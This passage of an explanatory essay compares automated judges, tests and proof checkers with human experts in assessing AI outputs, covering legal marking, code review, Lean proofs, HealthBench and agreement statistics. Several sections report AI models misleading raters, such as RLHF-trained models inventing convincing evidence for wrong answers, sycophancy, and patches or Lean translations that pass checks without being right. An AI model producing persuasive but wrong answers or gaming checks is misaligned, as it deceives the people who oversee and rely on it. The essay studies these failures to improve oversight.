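| Total (100) | 37 / 88 | 30 / 90 | 8 / 85 |

The pass mark was 50, so the examiners failed all three and the judge model passed all three easily. The examiners' totals differed by up to 29 points, while the judge model's differed by only 5 and reversed the examiners' order for the top two, so subtracting a constant from the judge model's marks wouldn't correct them. As a training signal, the judge model's marks would barely have distinguished the best judgment from the worst.

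Karp and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the two markers' scores to legal provisions and the flow of the reasoning. But their figures suggest that most of it came from legal provisions and the analysis of the facts, which account for 50 of the 51 points between the two totals for GPT-4.1. The two markers nearly agreed on language, at least for the two larger models.

The examiners' comments describe mistakes about which issue matters most, which are hard to see without knowing the law. Bielik misidentified the central question, confusing a ban on supplementing documents with whether an offer met the requirements. GPT-4.1 invented a legal problem and supported its answer with irrelevant rulings. Claude cited articles that don't exist. Yet each answer had provisions, facts and a conclusion, and a judge model that checks for those elements will find them. GPT-4.1's polished text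 misled even the committee for a while, and one comment was that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully".

Some legal claims also cannot be decided on the facts given. Karp and colleagues included a separate label for these in the system that wrote the judgments, because an unfounded claim is dismissed, while a claim with missing facts would normally lead to a request for more information. A scoring scheme with only "upheld" and "dismissed" would not distinguish the two.

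The experiment was small, with one case, three answers and one judge model that is now old. A current model might mark much better. The examiners probably knew that the answers came from AI, since the models sat the exam after the official candidates had finished, and Karp and colleagues don't give the human candidates' marks for comparison. But the judge model had the criteria and the correct analysis and still couldn't apply them as the examiners did.

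### Code that passes the tests

Programmers can test code automatically as well as ask experts to review it. In a study published in March 2026, four active maintainers of three open-source projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 had written the patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave a reason, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

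The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and they accepted only 68% of them. The researchers therefore divided the AI acceptance rates by 0.68, so that a model whose patches were accepted as often as the human ones would score 100%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that had passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests.

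Some of the rejected patches were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke code elsewhere in the project or didn't solve the original problem. The tests seldom failed an acceptable patch. The maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 tasks and found an acceptable one for only one task. So the maintainers caught nearly everything the tests caught and a good deal more. The tests are still worth running first, because they spare the maintainers from reading patches that don't work.

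Maintainers accepted 68% of the 47 human patches. If all 47 were sound, the maintainers wrongly rejected about a third of them. At that rate, an expert would discard about 256 of the 800 sound outputs in the example, which is more than the total number of flawed outputs, 200. Because the sample is so small, the true acceptance rate could be 13 points higher or lower, which would change the size of the adjustment.

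Unlike human contributors, the models had no chance to revise a patch after criticism, which put them at a disadvantage. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may write code that maintainers accept more often.

### When style wins approval

A committee of procurement lawyers can recognise that a well-written judgment is wrong if they read it closely. Most people who rate model outputs have less training and less time. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which people judged assertive answers to be more factual than they were and preferred answers that agreed with their own views. Models built to imitate human ratings also gave higher scores to longer answers.

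The effect of length and style on people's preferences is easy to overstate. In the data analysed in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), the answers people chose were on average only about three words longer than the ones they rejected. People can also prefer an answer for its style without choosing style over truth. Participants in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026) rated annotations by a human and by an AI as about equally accurate, but 43.9% preferred the AI's overall and 23.4% preferred the human's, which the study attributes to style and structure. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site where people compare chatbots, notes that such effects are hard to separate from what users really want.

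Even a small preference for longer or more confident answers can matter in training, because a generator can usually add length or confidence much more easily than it can make an answer correct.

Adding a reward model or judge model to a team of human raters may not catch much of the flattery they miss, because these models can have the same weaknesses. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared people's preferences with those of both kinds of model on answers altered to be, for example, vaguer or more flattering. Reward models favoured agreeable answers about as much as people did, and favoured vague or jargon-filled answers more. Judge models favoured both vague and agreeable answers more than people did.

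Does training on people's approval make errors harder for them to see? Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with questions about long stories and with programming problems. They trained models on rewards meant to resemble human approval, then asked people to judge the answers within three minutes for a story and ten for a program. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. People also accepted more of the wrong answers:

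| Task and training reward | Wrong answers accepted, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The raters spent slightly longer on each program and wrote slightly more tests for it, so they hadn't become lazier. But the trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers about the stories, and their wrong programs were harder to read.

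Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then examined the code and found serious problems with the training, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). The reward models never saw the stories. The generator saw only the beginning of each one, which in about 87% of cases wasn't enough to determine the answer. Because it had little chance of learning to answer correctly, it learned to sound correct instead. They re-ran only the setting with the general reward model, fixing these faults and using a newer model, and training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the human ratings or re-run the programming experiment, in which roughly a third of the problems had been cut short.

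The experiment is good evidence that people accept more wrong answers when a model argues well, but weak evidence that ordinary training produces such a model. A team that asked experts to rate summaries without the original documents would create much the same conditions as the bugs did. Chandna and colleagues also accept that training on users' feedback has given models in real products an incentive to mislead, and OpenAI's sycophantic update is at least a related case.

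### Rare inputs, exact rules and long proofs

In a pilot study for the programming experiment, Wen and colleagues found that people wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, all with simple inputs. The benchmark averaged 34 tests per problem. A program that fails only on very large numbers would probably pass the people's tests but fail the benchmark's. Other people had written the benchmark's tests with no time limit, so the automated check also relied on human work, but a computer could repeat those tests on every new program at almost no cost.

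Computers are also better at applying an exact rule consistently. On the same case, the Polish examiners criticised Claude for naming a one-member panel instead of a three-member one, and GPT-4.1 for naming a panel of several members instead of one. Either the examiners made a mistake or Karp and colleagues misreported their criticisms. A few lines of code would have applied the same rule to both answers.

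To check filing deadlines, the researchers used a language model to extract the relevant dates from the case and a program to calculate the deadline. On 101 past cases, GPT-4.1 averaged 98% accuracy on facts such as dates, fees and the number of days allowed. Only 4% of the appeals in that dataset were late, and a person who finds 24 appeals in a row on time may well stop checking carefully.

Automated checking has the clearest advantage in long arguments. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that every step of a formal proof must be checked against the basic rules of logic and the foundations of mathematics. A computer normally does the checking because there are so many steps. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs.

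In October 2026 the company Axiom Math published a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians had written the original proof, which runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines of Lean. Formalizing the proof exposed errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as typing errors, mistakes in tables and missing hypotheses, but Axiom had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published record.

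The most substantial error concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a technical result that helps to show that the list of finite simple groups is complete. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, explains that Axiom found counterexamples to an assertion on which the theorem's 1986 proof depended. The theorem is true, but the published proof had been faulty for 40 years. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, took a different route to the same result.

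The length of the original proof may explain how experts could miss this. If each page has 20 steps, the proof has 300,000. If one step in a thousand is wrong, there are 300 errors, and expert readers who catch 99% of them still miss three. Mathematicians also rely on published theorems without rechecking them, so anyone who used this one got true results and had no reason to look at its proof.

Lean only checks that a proof establishes the statement it is given, and someone still has to decide whether that is the intended statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns positive whole numbers:

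$$\forall\, a,b,c,n\in\mathbb{N}:\quad n\ge 3 \;\Rightarrow\; a^n+b^n\ne c^n$$

In Lean, the statement that $x^3+y^3=z^3$ has no solutions in the natural numbers is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and $0^3+0^3=0^3$. Lean accepts it as a statement but would reject any proof of it. A true statement that is weaker than intended is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large set of mathematics papers, some with Lean code. Of the 290 theorems that came with code, Xena counts about 38 whose code doesn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed could easily assume so.

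For the classification of finite simple groups, the crucial definitions take up about 5,600 lines. The Xena post reports that its author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups, and it calls the existence of the proof the best evidence that the statement is right. That is reasonable, since a wrongly defined group would probably have made the list wrong and the statement impossible to prove. But an expert could also read the definitions, which make up only about one in every 7,700 lines of the project, so the computer has left the expert much less to check.

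A Lean proof also doesn't establish that a written proof of the same theorem is correct. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to the written proof it was supposed to verify. An AI that translates a proof into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it, leaving any mistake in the written version that people read.

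Definitions need continuing expert review. Guu (2026) argues in *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* that somebody has to check that later updates preserve their meaning. Otherwise, other work builds on definitions nobody has checked, even though the code still passes automated checks.

### Which signal to use for which error

| Error | Signal most likely to catch it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A fault nobody listed in advance, such as a newly flattering model | Expert, perhaps only as a feeling that something is off | Nobody has written a test for it yet |
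| A task that can't be done as asked | Expert who reads the task | A test fails in the same way whether the task or the answer is wrong |
| An answer to the wrong question | Expert in the field | Every expected element may be present, and only someone who knows the subject can tell which one matters |
| Fluent text that is professionally wrong | Expert with enough time and the source documents | Hurried raters and judge models both tend to reward style |
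| Code that works but doesn't fit the project | Maintainer | Tests run the code and don't measure how well it suits the rest of the project |
| A broken exact rule, such as a missed deadline | Program | It applies the same rule every time, provided it has the right facts |
| A failure on rare inputs | Large test suite | People try a few simple inputs, but a suite can include hundreds if someone has written them |
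| A false step in a long argument | Formal proof checker | It checks every step, while readers take earlier results on trust |
| A formal statement that means something other than intended | Expert who reads the definitions | The checker has no access to what the mathematician meant |

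## Measuring how far an automated judge agrees with experts

The judge model in the Polish legal exam passed three answers that the examiners had failed. To catch such a gap before training on an automated signal, or letting it replace some expert verdicts, a team has to compare it with experts on the task in question:

1. Draw a random sample of outputs from the current generator, not an earlier one.
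2. Have at least two experts accept or reject every output independently, without seeing each other's verdicts or the judge's. Afterwards, ask them what was wrong with each rejected output and how serious it was.
3. Calculate how often the experts agree with each other, and then how often the judge agrees with each expert.
4. Calculate the judge's agreement again for each type of fault and each level of severity.

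Whether a judge agrees with experts often enough depends on how often the experts agree with each other. Agreeing with an expert on 75% of outputs is poor if two experts agree on 95%, but good if they agree on 75%.

The breakdown by severity matters because, when trivial faults are common and serious ones are rare, a judge can miss most of the serious ones and still have a high overall catch rate. Suppose the experts find 50 clumsy sentences and 10 wrong drug doses. A judge that catches 45 of the clumsy sentences and 2 of the wrong doses has caught 78% of the faults but is too unreliable to check doses.

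The sample also has to be larger when faults are rare. If a tenth of outputs are faulty, 100 outputs contain about ten faults, and a judge that catches five of them could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 20% to 80%. Collecting several hundred labels is practical when each verdict is quick. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026), an expert made 2,100 yes-or-no judgements on economics essays in a little over 13 hours, or about 22 seconds each.

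### Raw agreement, kappa and macro-F1

Raw agreement is the share of outputs on which the judge and the expert give the same verdict. Cohen's kappa corrects it for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each accepted outputs at their usual rate:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},\qquad p_e=ab+(1-a)(1-b)$$

Here $p_o$ is raw agreement, and $a$ and $b$ are the shares of outputs that the expert and the judge accept. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

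Macro-F1 gives "accept" and "reject" equal weight, however rare rejections are. For each verdict $v$,

$$F_1(v)=\frac{2\times\text{outputs to which both gave }v}{\text{times the expert gave }v+\text{times the judge gave }v}$$

and macro-F1 is the plain average of the two results.

Suppose experts accept 90 of 100 answers. A judge that accepts everything agrees with them 90% of the time. But chance agreement is also $0.9\times 1+0.1\times 0=0.9$, so kappa is 0. Two much better judges would have the same raw agreement:

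| Judge | Faulty answers caught, of 10 | Sound answers rejected, of 90 | Raw agreement | Kappa | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0 | 0.47 |
| Catches half the faults | 5 | 5 | 90% | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Catches every fault | 10 | 10 | 90% | 0.62 | 0.80 |

In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) trained a small judge model on physicians' scores, repeating the rarer scores so that the model had enough examples of them. Without that step, kappa on one task fell from 0.72 to 0.51 while raw agreement stayed about the same, because the judge gave the most common scores more often.

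*MedCaseAgent* (2026), which describes a system that writes case reports on rare diseases, is an extreme case. Clinicians and the judge both passed the output in all 30 paired checks for hallucination (invented content). Their agreement was perfect, but a judge that passes everything would have agreed just as often. Kappa is undefined here, because chance agreement is also 100% and the formula gives zero divided by zero. The team would have to include some reports with known hallucinations to find out whether the judge can catch one.

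Kappa, however, depends on how common faults are. A judge that catches 80% of faults and wrongly rejects 10% of sound outputs has a kappa of 0.70 if half the outputs are faulty. If the generator improves until only 5% are faulty, kappa falls to 0.39, although the judge is no worse and raw agreement has risen from 85% to about 90%. It is therefore best to report the share of faults caught and the share of sound outputs rejected alongside any summary figure.

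When answers are scored on a scale, many studies count two scores as agreeing if they are within a point or two of each other. This is generous, because two people who pick numbers at random on a five-point scale will be within one point of each other 52% of the time. Correlation does not detect a constant offset, so a judge that scores every answer exactly two points too high still correlates perfectly with the experts. This offset is harmless if training uses only the differences between scores, but not if a pass mark decides which outputs to keep.

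### Two reviews of judge models in health care

Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, reviewed 49 studies and reported a range of agreement for each of three kinds of task. Their supplementary tables show what went into each range:

| Task | Agreement | Statistics in the studies listed |
|---|---|---|
| Structured, such as extracting data from records | 0.82–0.93 | Intraclass correlation, raw percentages and, in one case, the share of usable outputs |
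| Semi-structured, such as summaries and reports | 0.64–0.79 | Three kinds of correlation, kappa and average error |
| Complex reasoning, such as diagnosis and safety | 0.47–0.71 | Intraclass correlation, macro-F1 and raw percentages |

The 0.47 for complex reasoning is an intraclass correlation, which compares how much scores vary between outputs with how much they vary between raters. The 0.71 is a macro-F1, so the two figures aren't on the same scale, and neither is comparable with the raw percentages among the structured tasks. In such a table, developers could report the judge that caught every fault in the earlier example as 0.90, 0.80 or 0.62, depending on which statistic they chose.

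Judges probably agree with experts less on harder tasks, but these ranges don't show how much less. Experts also agree with each other less on those tasks. In the study that reported the 0.47, the clinicians' intraclass correlation with one another was only 0.43. The review warns that direct comparisons between the figures need caution.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and reported each agreement statistic separately. Raw agreement with experts ranged from 0.66 to 0.96 in 13 studies, with a median of 0.83. Kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 in 10 studies, with a median of 0.78, and correlation ranged from 0.40 to 0.94 in 13 studies, with a median of 0.69. The medians come from different sets of studies and tasks, so the gap between 0.83 and 0.78 doesn't measure the effect of correcting for chance. In one study that reported both statistics on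 the same data, raw agreement was 0.80 and kappa was 0.59.

The choice of expert reference can matter even more. In another of the 134 studies, a judge's agreement was 0.83 when it had to match at least one expert and 0.51 when it had to match the majority. Matching at least one expert is easy because, when experts are split between yes and no, either answer counts as a match. A fair comparison measures the judge's agreement with one expert at a time and measures agreement between experts the same way.

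A judge can also agree well with people on ordinary material but poorly on the errors it is meant to catch. When Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts, its kappa with human annotators was 0.78 on the original concepts and 0.24 on altered ones.

Most of the studies in the MedJUDGE review wouldn't have found such a failure. Thirteen of the 49 used no human experts, the rest used a median of three, and none tested whether the judge distinguished minor errors from dangerous ones. The review also describes "shared ignorance", in which a judge and a generator that learned from similar data may have the same gaps in their knowledge, so that the judge approves the generator's errors. Comparing one model's verdicts with another's can't reveal these errors, but an expert may spot them.

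### Frontier models as judges of clinical reasoning

Buckley and colleagues compared recent models with physicians on five tasks, giving each model only the published rubric. The table shows how often two physicians agreed with each other and how often the best commercial model agreed with physicians.

| Task | Physicians with each other | Best model with physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching cases (NEJM Healer) | 77% | 82% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
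| Real emergency department cases | 88% | 91% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Landmark diagnostic cases | 67% | 68% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Published diagnostic puzzles (NEJM case conferences) | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Decisions about treatment (Grey Matters) | 95% | 84% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

The results slightly overstate how well the models agree with physicians, because Buckley and colleagues could pick the best model for each task only after seeing the physicians' scores. No single model matched the physicians on all five tasks. On the landmark cases, Claude and GPT-5 agreed with physicians less than a third of the time, compared with 68% for Gemini. The makers of all three have since released stronger models, but a team still can't tell from a model's general ability whether it will mark a particular task as experts do.

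There is also no simple correction for a model's strictness, because it can vary with the task. Claude scored the diagnostic puzzles lower than physicians did (an average of 71% against 88%) but scored the emergency cases higher (82% against 78%). The direction also differs between studies. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four judge models were all more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians about whether answers expressed enough uncertainty. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a panel of judge models tended to be harsher than clinicians, and their scores were within a point of the clinicians' least often on clinical safety (79% of the time).

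Combining several judges is a common remedy, but it works well only if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong 15% of the time and err independently, their majority is wrong about 6% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, which the MedJUDGE review assumes for models from the same family, the majority is wrong about 11% of the time. In Buckley and colleagues' experiment, combining Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 gave 44% agreement on the landmark cases, far below Gemini alone.

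Fine-tuning on a small amount of expert marking helped more. Buckley and colleagues fine-tuned an open model with 32 billion parameters on physicians' scores for 2 to 46 cases per task, and its agreement with physicians rose on every task, by 4 to 15 percentage points. On the landmark cases, training on 93 scored answers to two cases raised agreement from 46% to 61%. Showing the same model a few scored examples in its prompt was less reliable and lowered agreement on the teaching cases from 76% to 67%.

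High agreement with experts doesn't guarantee that their standard was good. Using their trained judge, Buckley and colleagues found that GPT-5 could score at least 80% of the available marks on four of five treatment questions after reading about 40 words of the case. They suggest that the rubrics may give marks for good guesses. If so, a judge that closely matches the physicians' scoring will give marks for those guesses too.

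### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known attempt to check a judge model against many physicians. It has 5,000 realistic conversations about health, written with 262 physicians from 60 countries. Physicians wrote a checklist for each conversation. According to TechRound, the checklists contain 48,562 criteria, each of which can raise an answer's score by up to 10 points or lower it. GPT-4.1 decides which criteria an answer meets. Some developers now train models on checklists like these, so the grader's mistakes can affect what a model learns as well as how it ranks.

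To test the grader, OpenAI had physicians judge whether answers met 34 widely applicable criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed the resulting 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. Two physicians usually judged each case (one criterion applied to one answer), and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

GPT-4.1 had a macro-F1 of 0.709 against the physicians. Physicians said the criterion was met in 77% of their judgements, so a grader that always said "met" would score about 0.44. The MedJUDGE review gives ranges of 0.57 to 0.71 for agreement between a model and a physician, and 0.57 to 0.73 for agreement between two physicians. On this test, then, the grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other.

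That standard is lower than it sounds. Two physicians agreed about 78% of the time, but because 77% of verdicts were positive, they would have agreed about 65% of the time by chance. Their kappa was therefore only about 0.38.

OpenAI also compared the models' answers with physicians' own. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that physicians writing without help scored lowest. Physicians who edited answers from the September 2024 models improved them. By April 2025, unedited answers from OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 outscored the physicians.

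This doesn't show that the models were better doctors. Physicians rarely write long chat replies, and answers score higher on a checklist when they cover more of its items. GPT-4.1 was one of the models being compared and also the grader, although Buckley and colleagues found no consistent sign of newer models favouring their own answers on four clinical tasks. Still, if physicians can no longer improve a model's answers by rewriting them, their time may be better spent deciding what a good answer should contain.

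OpenAI released *HealthBench Professional*, its successor to HealthBench, in April 2026. It covers tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT: advice on a patient's care, writing and documentation, and medical research. At least three physicians wrote and revised the rubric for each example over three rounds. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 outscored physicians even when the physicians had unlimited time and web access. OpenAI had chosen examples partly because its own models found them difficult, which should have worked against GPT-5.4. However, the comparison measures how well answers satisfy a rubric and doesn't measure patient outcomes.

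### Why experts disagree, and what a reward model can learn from them

Disagreement between experts has several possible causes, and each calls for a different response.

| Cause | How to recognise it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, such as a lapse of attention | An expert who judges the same output again weeks later often changes the verdict | Collect more verdicts per output |
| Missing context | The experts agree once they have the missing facts | Add the facts to the task |
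| A vague criterion | The experts explain it differently | Rewrite it |
| A real difference of professional opinion | Each expert repeats the same verdict, and discussion doesn't settle it | Decide whose standard to use |

Lu and colleagues describe a vague criterion in a rubric for economics essays, which asked for "a thoughtful and well-reasoned solution". One teaching assistant expected a full explanation of why the solution would work, while another was satisfied if the student named a solution.

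Borgohain and Mariathas studied why physicians disagreed in HealthBench. Differences in physicians' strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Removing the votes of seven unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points, so screening out harsh or lenient experts would hardly have reduced disagreement.

Missing context had a clearer effect. When a question lacked information or was ambiguously phrased, the odds that physicians disagreed were about 2.5 times as high. If they normally disagreed on 20% of cases, they would disagree on about 39% of these. Questions with no settled medical answer caused no extra disagreement, perhaps because physicians agreed that a good answer should admit the uncertainty.

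Even so, missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Most of the variation depended on the particular case in ways that Borgohain and Mariathas couldn't predict. The data can't show how much was noise and how much was real difference of opinion, because no physician judged the same case twice. A team collecting its own labels can find out by showing each expert some outputs twice without telling them.

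Disagreement among experts limits what any reward model can learn. Suppose a share $q$ of experts would accept a given output. A reward model trained to minimise squared error does best by predicting $q$, which still leaves an expected error of $q(1-q)$, however many verdicts it was trained on. If $q$ is 0.5, the only information its score gives the generator is that experts are evenly split.

However, a judge can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other. If a fraction $q$ of experts would accept an output, two randomly chosen experts agree with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$, while a judge that always gives the majority's verdict agrees with a random expert with probability $\max(q,1-q)$. For $q=0.7$, those probabilities are 58% and 70%. This could explain why Claude agreed with physicians more often than they agreed with each other on the teaching cases. It may have learned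 the typical physician's view without knowing more medicine than they do.

How much extra labelling helps depends on why experts disagree. Suppose all the disagreement between physicians in HealthBench were noise, and physicians made errors independently and at the same rate. Two physicians who agree 78% of the time would then each be right about 87% of the time, and the majority of three would be right about 96% of the time. Even a perfect judge would agree with a single physician on only about 87% of cases, so comparing it with one physician would understate its accuracy.

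If the disagreement came entirely from real differences of opinion, adding physicians would only measure the split more precisely. The team would have to choose a standard, and a judge trained on one group's scores would learn that group's preferences. Buckley and colleagues suggest retraining the judge on scores from a different group, such as specialists instead of generalists, to see whether a study's conclusions change.

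### When experts see the machine's verdict first

Experts who see the judge's verdict first may stay close to it, an effect called anchoring. Measured agreement then rises even though the judge is no better.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers, who were not experts, to check and correct greenhouse gas emissions figures that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had planted the errors. Workers caught 82% of the errors in which digits were wrong, but only 31% of those they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules.

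Half the workers had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures than the others. They also changed fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, compared with 66%). A team that looked only at accuracy would have missed the problem. This is a reason to collect all the verdicts before asking experts to describe the faults, so that rejecting an output takes no more effort than accepting it.

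Workers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it. Neither a bonus for accuracy nor seeing three wrong suggestions at the start made a clear difference.

Every worker saw a suggestion, though, so the experiment can't show how many errors workers would have caught without one. Some of the missed errors may simply have been hard to spot.

In a randomised trial by Lu and colleagues, eleven teaching assistants who knew the subject marked economics essays from 354 students, with AI suggestions for one assignment and without them for the other. The AI judged whether each essay met each item in the rubric, and the assistants, who could overrule it, kept 88.7% of its judgements. In a separate check of 60 essays, an expert agreed with the AI scorer 84.6% of the time.

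The four-point gap is consistent with anchoring but is weak evidence for it, because different people judged different sets of essays. The assistants also said they formed their own judgements before looking at the AI's, though Lu and colleagues didn't test whether they did.

The assistants' marks were also more consistent with each other when they used the AI, perhaps because they understood the rubric better or because they followed the same suggestions. Beck and colleagues point out that agreement between annotators can exaggerate the quality of their labels when they have all seen the same machine output. Such labels are a poor basis for estimating how far experts agree.

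Showing the suggestions may still be worthwhile when the aim is to improve feedback rather than to measure agreement. Students whose assistants had AI help improved their essays more, by about 5 percentage points on the final draft. However, an AI scored those drafts with the same method that had produced the suggestions, which may have favoured these students. There was no difference on a later test marked by people who didn't know which students had received AI-assisted feedback. The AI help didn't save the assistants any time either.

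A team that wants to show its experts the judge's verdicts can measure the anchoring by hiding the verdict for a random half of the outputs and comparing how often the experts disagree with the judge in each half. If they disagree with 20% of the hidden verdicts and 12% of the visible ones, seeing the verdict has removed about two-fifths of the disagreements. The team can also plant some wrong verdicts in both halves to see how many real errors the experts miss.

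## Having experts write the criteria and a model apply them

If a judge model marks a task much as experts do, the experts can write down their criteria and leave the marking to the model. The criteria may leave out something important, and the model may misapply them, so anyone testing this approach has to check for both problems.

### A dermatologist's checklists for skin images

Wang and colleagues used this approach, which they call MAGIC, for synthetic photographs of 20 skin conditions. Their dermatologist's checklists mostly describe features visible in a photograph, such as bull's-eye lesions with concentric rings for erythema multiforme.

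The generator turned each real photograph of one condition into two versions of a picture showing another condition on the same part of the body. GPT-4o gave each version five yes-or-no marks, and a program added them up. If neither version scored above two, both lost. Otherwise, the version with the higher total won, or both won if they tied. GPT-4o judged 1,024 pairs, which took 10,240 marks, and only 397 pairs had a single winner. The generator learned from each batch of eight pairs before it produced the next.

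To see whether the synthetic pictures were useful, the researchers trained two image classifiers, the small, older ResNet18 and the stronger DINOv2, to name the condition. They trained each on 3,100 real photographs, with or without 3,100 synthetic ones, and tested it on another 3,100 real photographs.

| Training images | ResNet18 accuracy | DINOv2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 29.31% | 49.89% |
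| Real and synthetic, no feedback | 31.45% (+2.14) | 50.71% (+0.82) |
| Real and synthetic, one-sentence checklists | 32.83% (+3.52) | 51.16% (+1.27) |
| Real and synthetic, five-item checklists | 38.33% (+9.02) | 55.01% (+5.12) |

Synthetic images helped a little even without feedback. Feedback based on the five-item checklists added a further 6.9 points on ResNet18 and 4.3 on DINOv2, while the one-sentence checklists added only 1.4 and 0.5, so most of the benefit of feedback depended on the detail in the checklists.

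One of the DINOv2 figures may be wrong. The row for one-sentence checklists matches, on all four measures, the row for another version of the method, which trained a reward model on GPT-4o's marks. The paper's text reports a gain of 2.21 points for the reward-model version, not 1.27, so the copying error is probably in that row rather than the checklist row. The ResNet18 figures don't have this problem.

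The checklists helped more when real images were scarce. With only 310 real photographs, DINOv2 reached 26.5%. Synthetic images without feedback raised this to 30.1%, and images from the generator trained with the five-item checklists raised it to 37.4%.

Medical experts also marked 200 images from each version of the generator on the same five items. The share meeting at least three rose from 18.5% without feedback to 55.5% with it. Training on GPT-4o's marks had clearly led to images that experts also marked higher, although 44.5% still met two items or fewer. But the experts used the checklist from training, so their marks couldn't reveal faults that it left out. Wang and colleagues don't report how often GPT-4o's marks matched a dermatologist's on the same image, which would have tested GPT-4o's marking directly.

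It's also unclear how much expert time the checklists saved. At ten seconds an image, a dermatologist could have judged all 2,048 images in under six hours, and writing 20 checklists at 15 minutes each would have taken five hours. The bigger advantage is probably that GPT-4o was available for all 128 batches, so a dermatologist didn't have to come back for each one.

### Letting models write the criteria as well

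Chung, El Darzi and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, had GPT-4o write a checklist for each disease and a description of each real training image. A second model, MedSigLIP, then scored the generated images. It converts a picture or a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives similar lists to pictures and texts that match. The reward for a generated image $\hat{x}$ of disease $y$ averages four parts:

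$$r=\tfrac14\big[\,s(\hat{x},\text{description})+s(\hat{x},\text{checklist})+\log p(y\mid\hat{x})+s(\hat{x},\text{real image})\,\big]$$

Here $s$ is the cosine similarity between two embeddings, and the real image is the one the description was based on. The third part is a classifier signal, where $p(y\mid\hat{x})$ is the probability that a classifier trained on disease labels assigns to the correct disease.

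This method uses a checklist more loosely than MAGIC, in which GPT-4o answered five separate questions about each skin image. MedSigLIP compares the image with the whole checklist at once, so a lesion of the wrong colour can still score well if the rest matches. However, the similarity score has a gradient, so training can adjust the generator directly without first comparing images to see which is better.

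Chung and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of image. Their alignment score measures the same four qualities as the reward, but with a different embedding model. They also trained a classifier on a mixture of real images and the synthetic ones. The last column below is the gain in accuracy multiplied by the number of held-out images.

| Images | Alignment score, without and with the reward | Classifier accuracy, without and with the reward | Extra images classified correctly |
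|---|---|---|---|
| Skin photographs | 0.376, 0.417 | 65.6%, 66.4% | About 25 of 3,100 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.354, 0.401 | 56.6%, 57.0% | About 2 of 495 |
| Breast tissue | 0.402, 0.417 | 79.5%, 83.8% | About 45 of 1,041 |
| Retinas | 0.497, 0.515 | 79.1%, 80.1% | About 2 of 196 |

A generator trained on these four qualities should score higher on them, so the classifier results are more informative. They show a clear gain only for breast tissue. For the skin images, the researchers also tested the reward with one part removed at a time. The alignment score fell most without the classifier part, from 0.417 to 0.401. It fell only to 0.411 without the checklist part, so the checklists were probably not the main source of the improvement.

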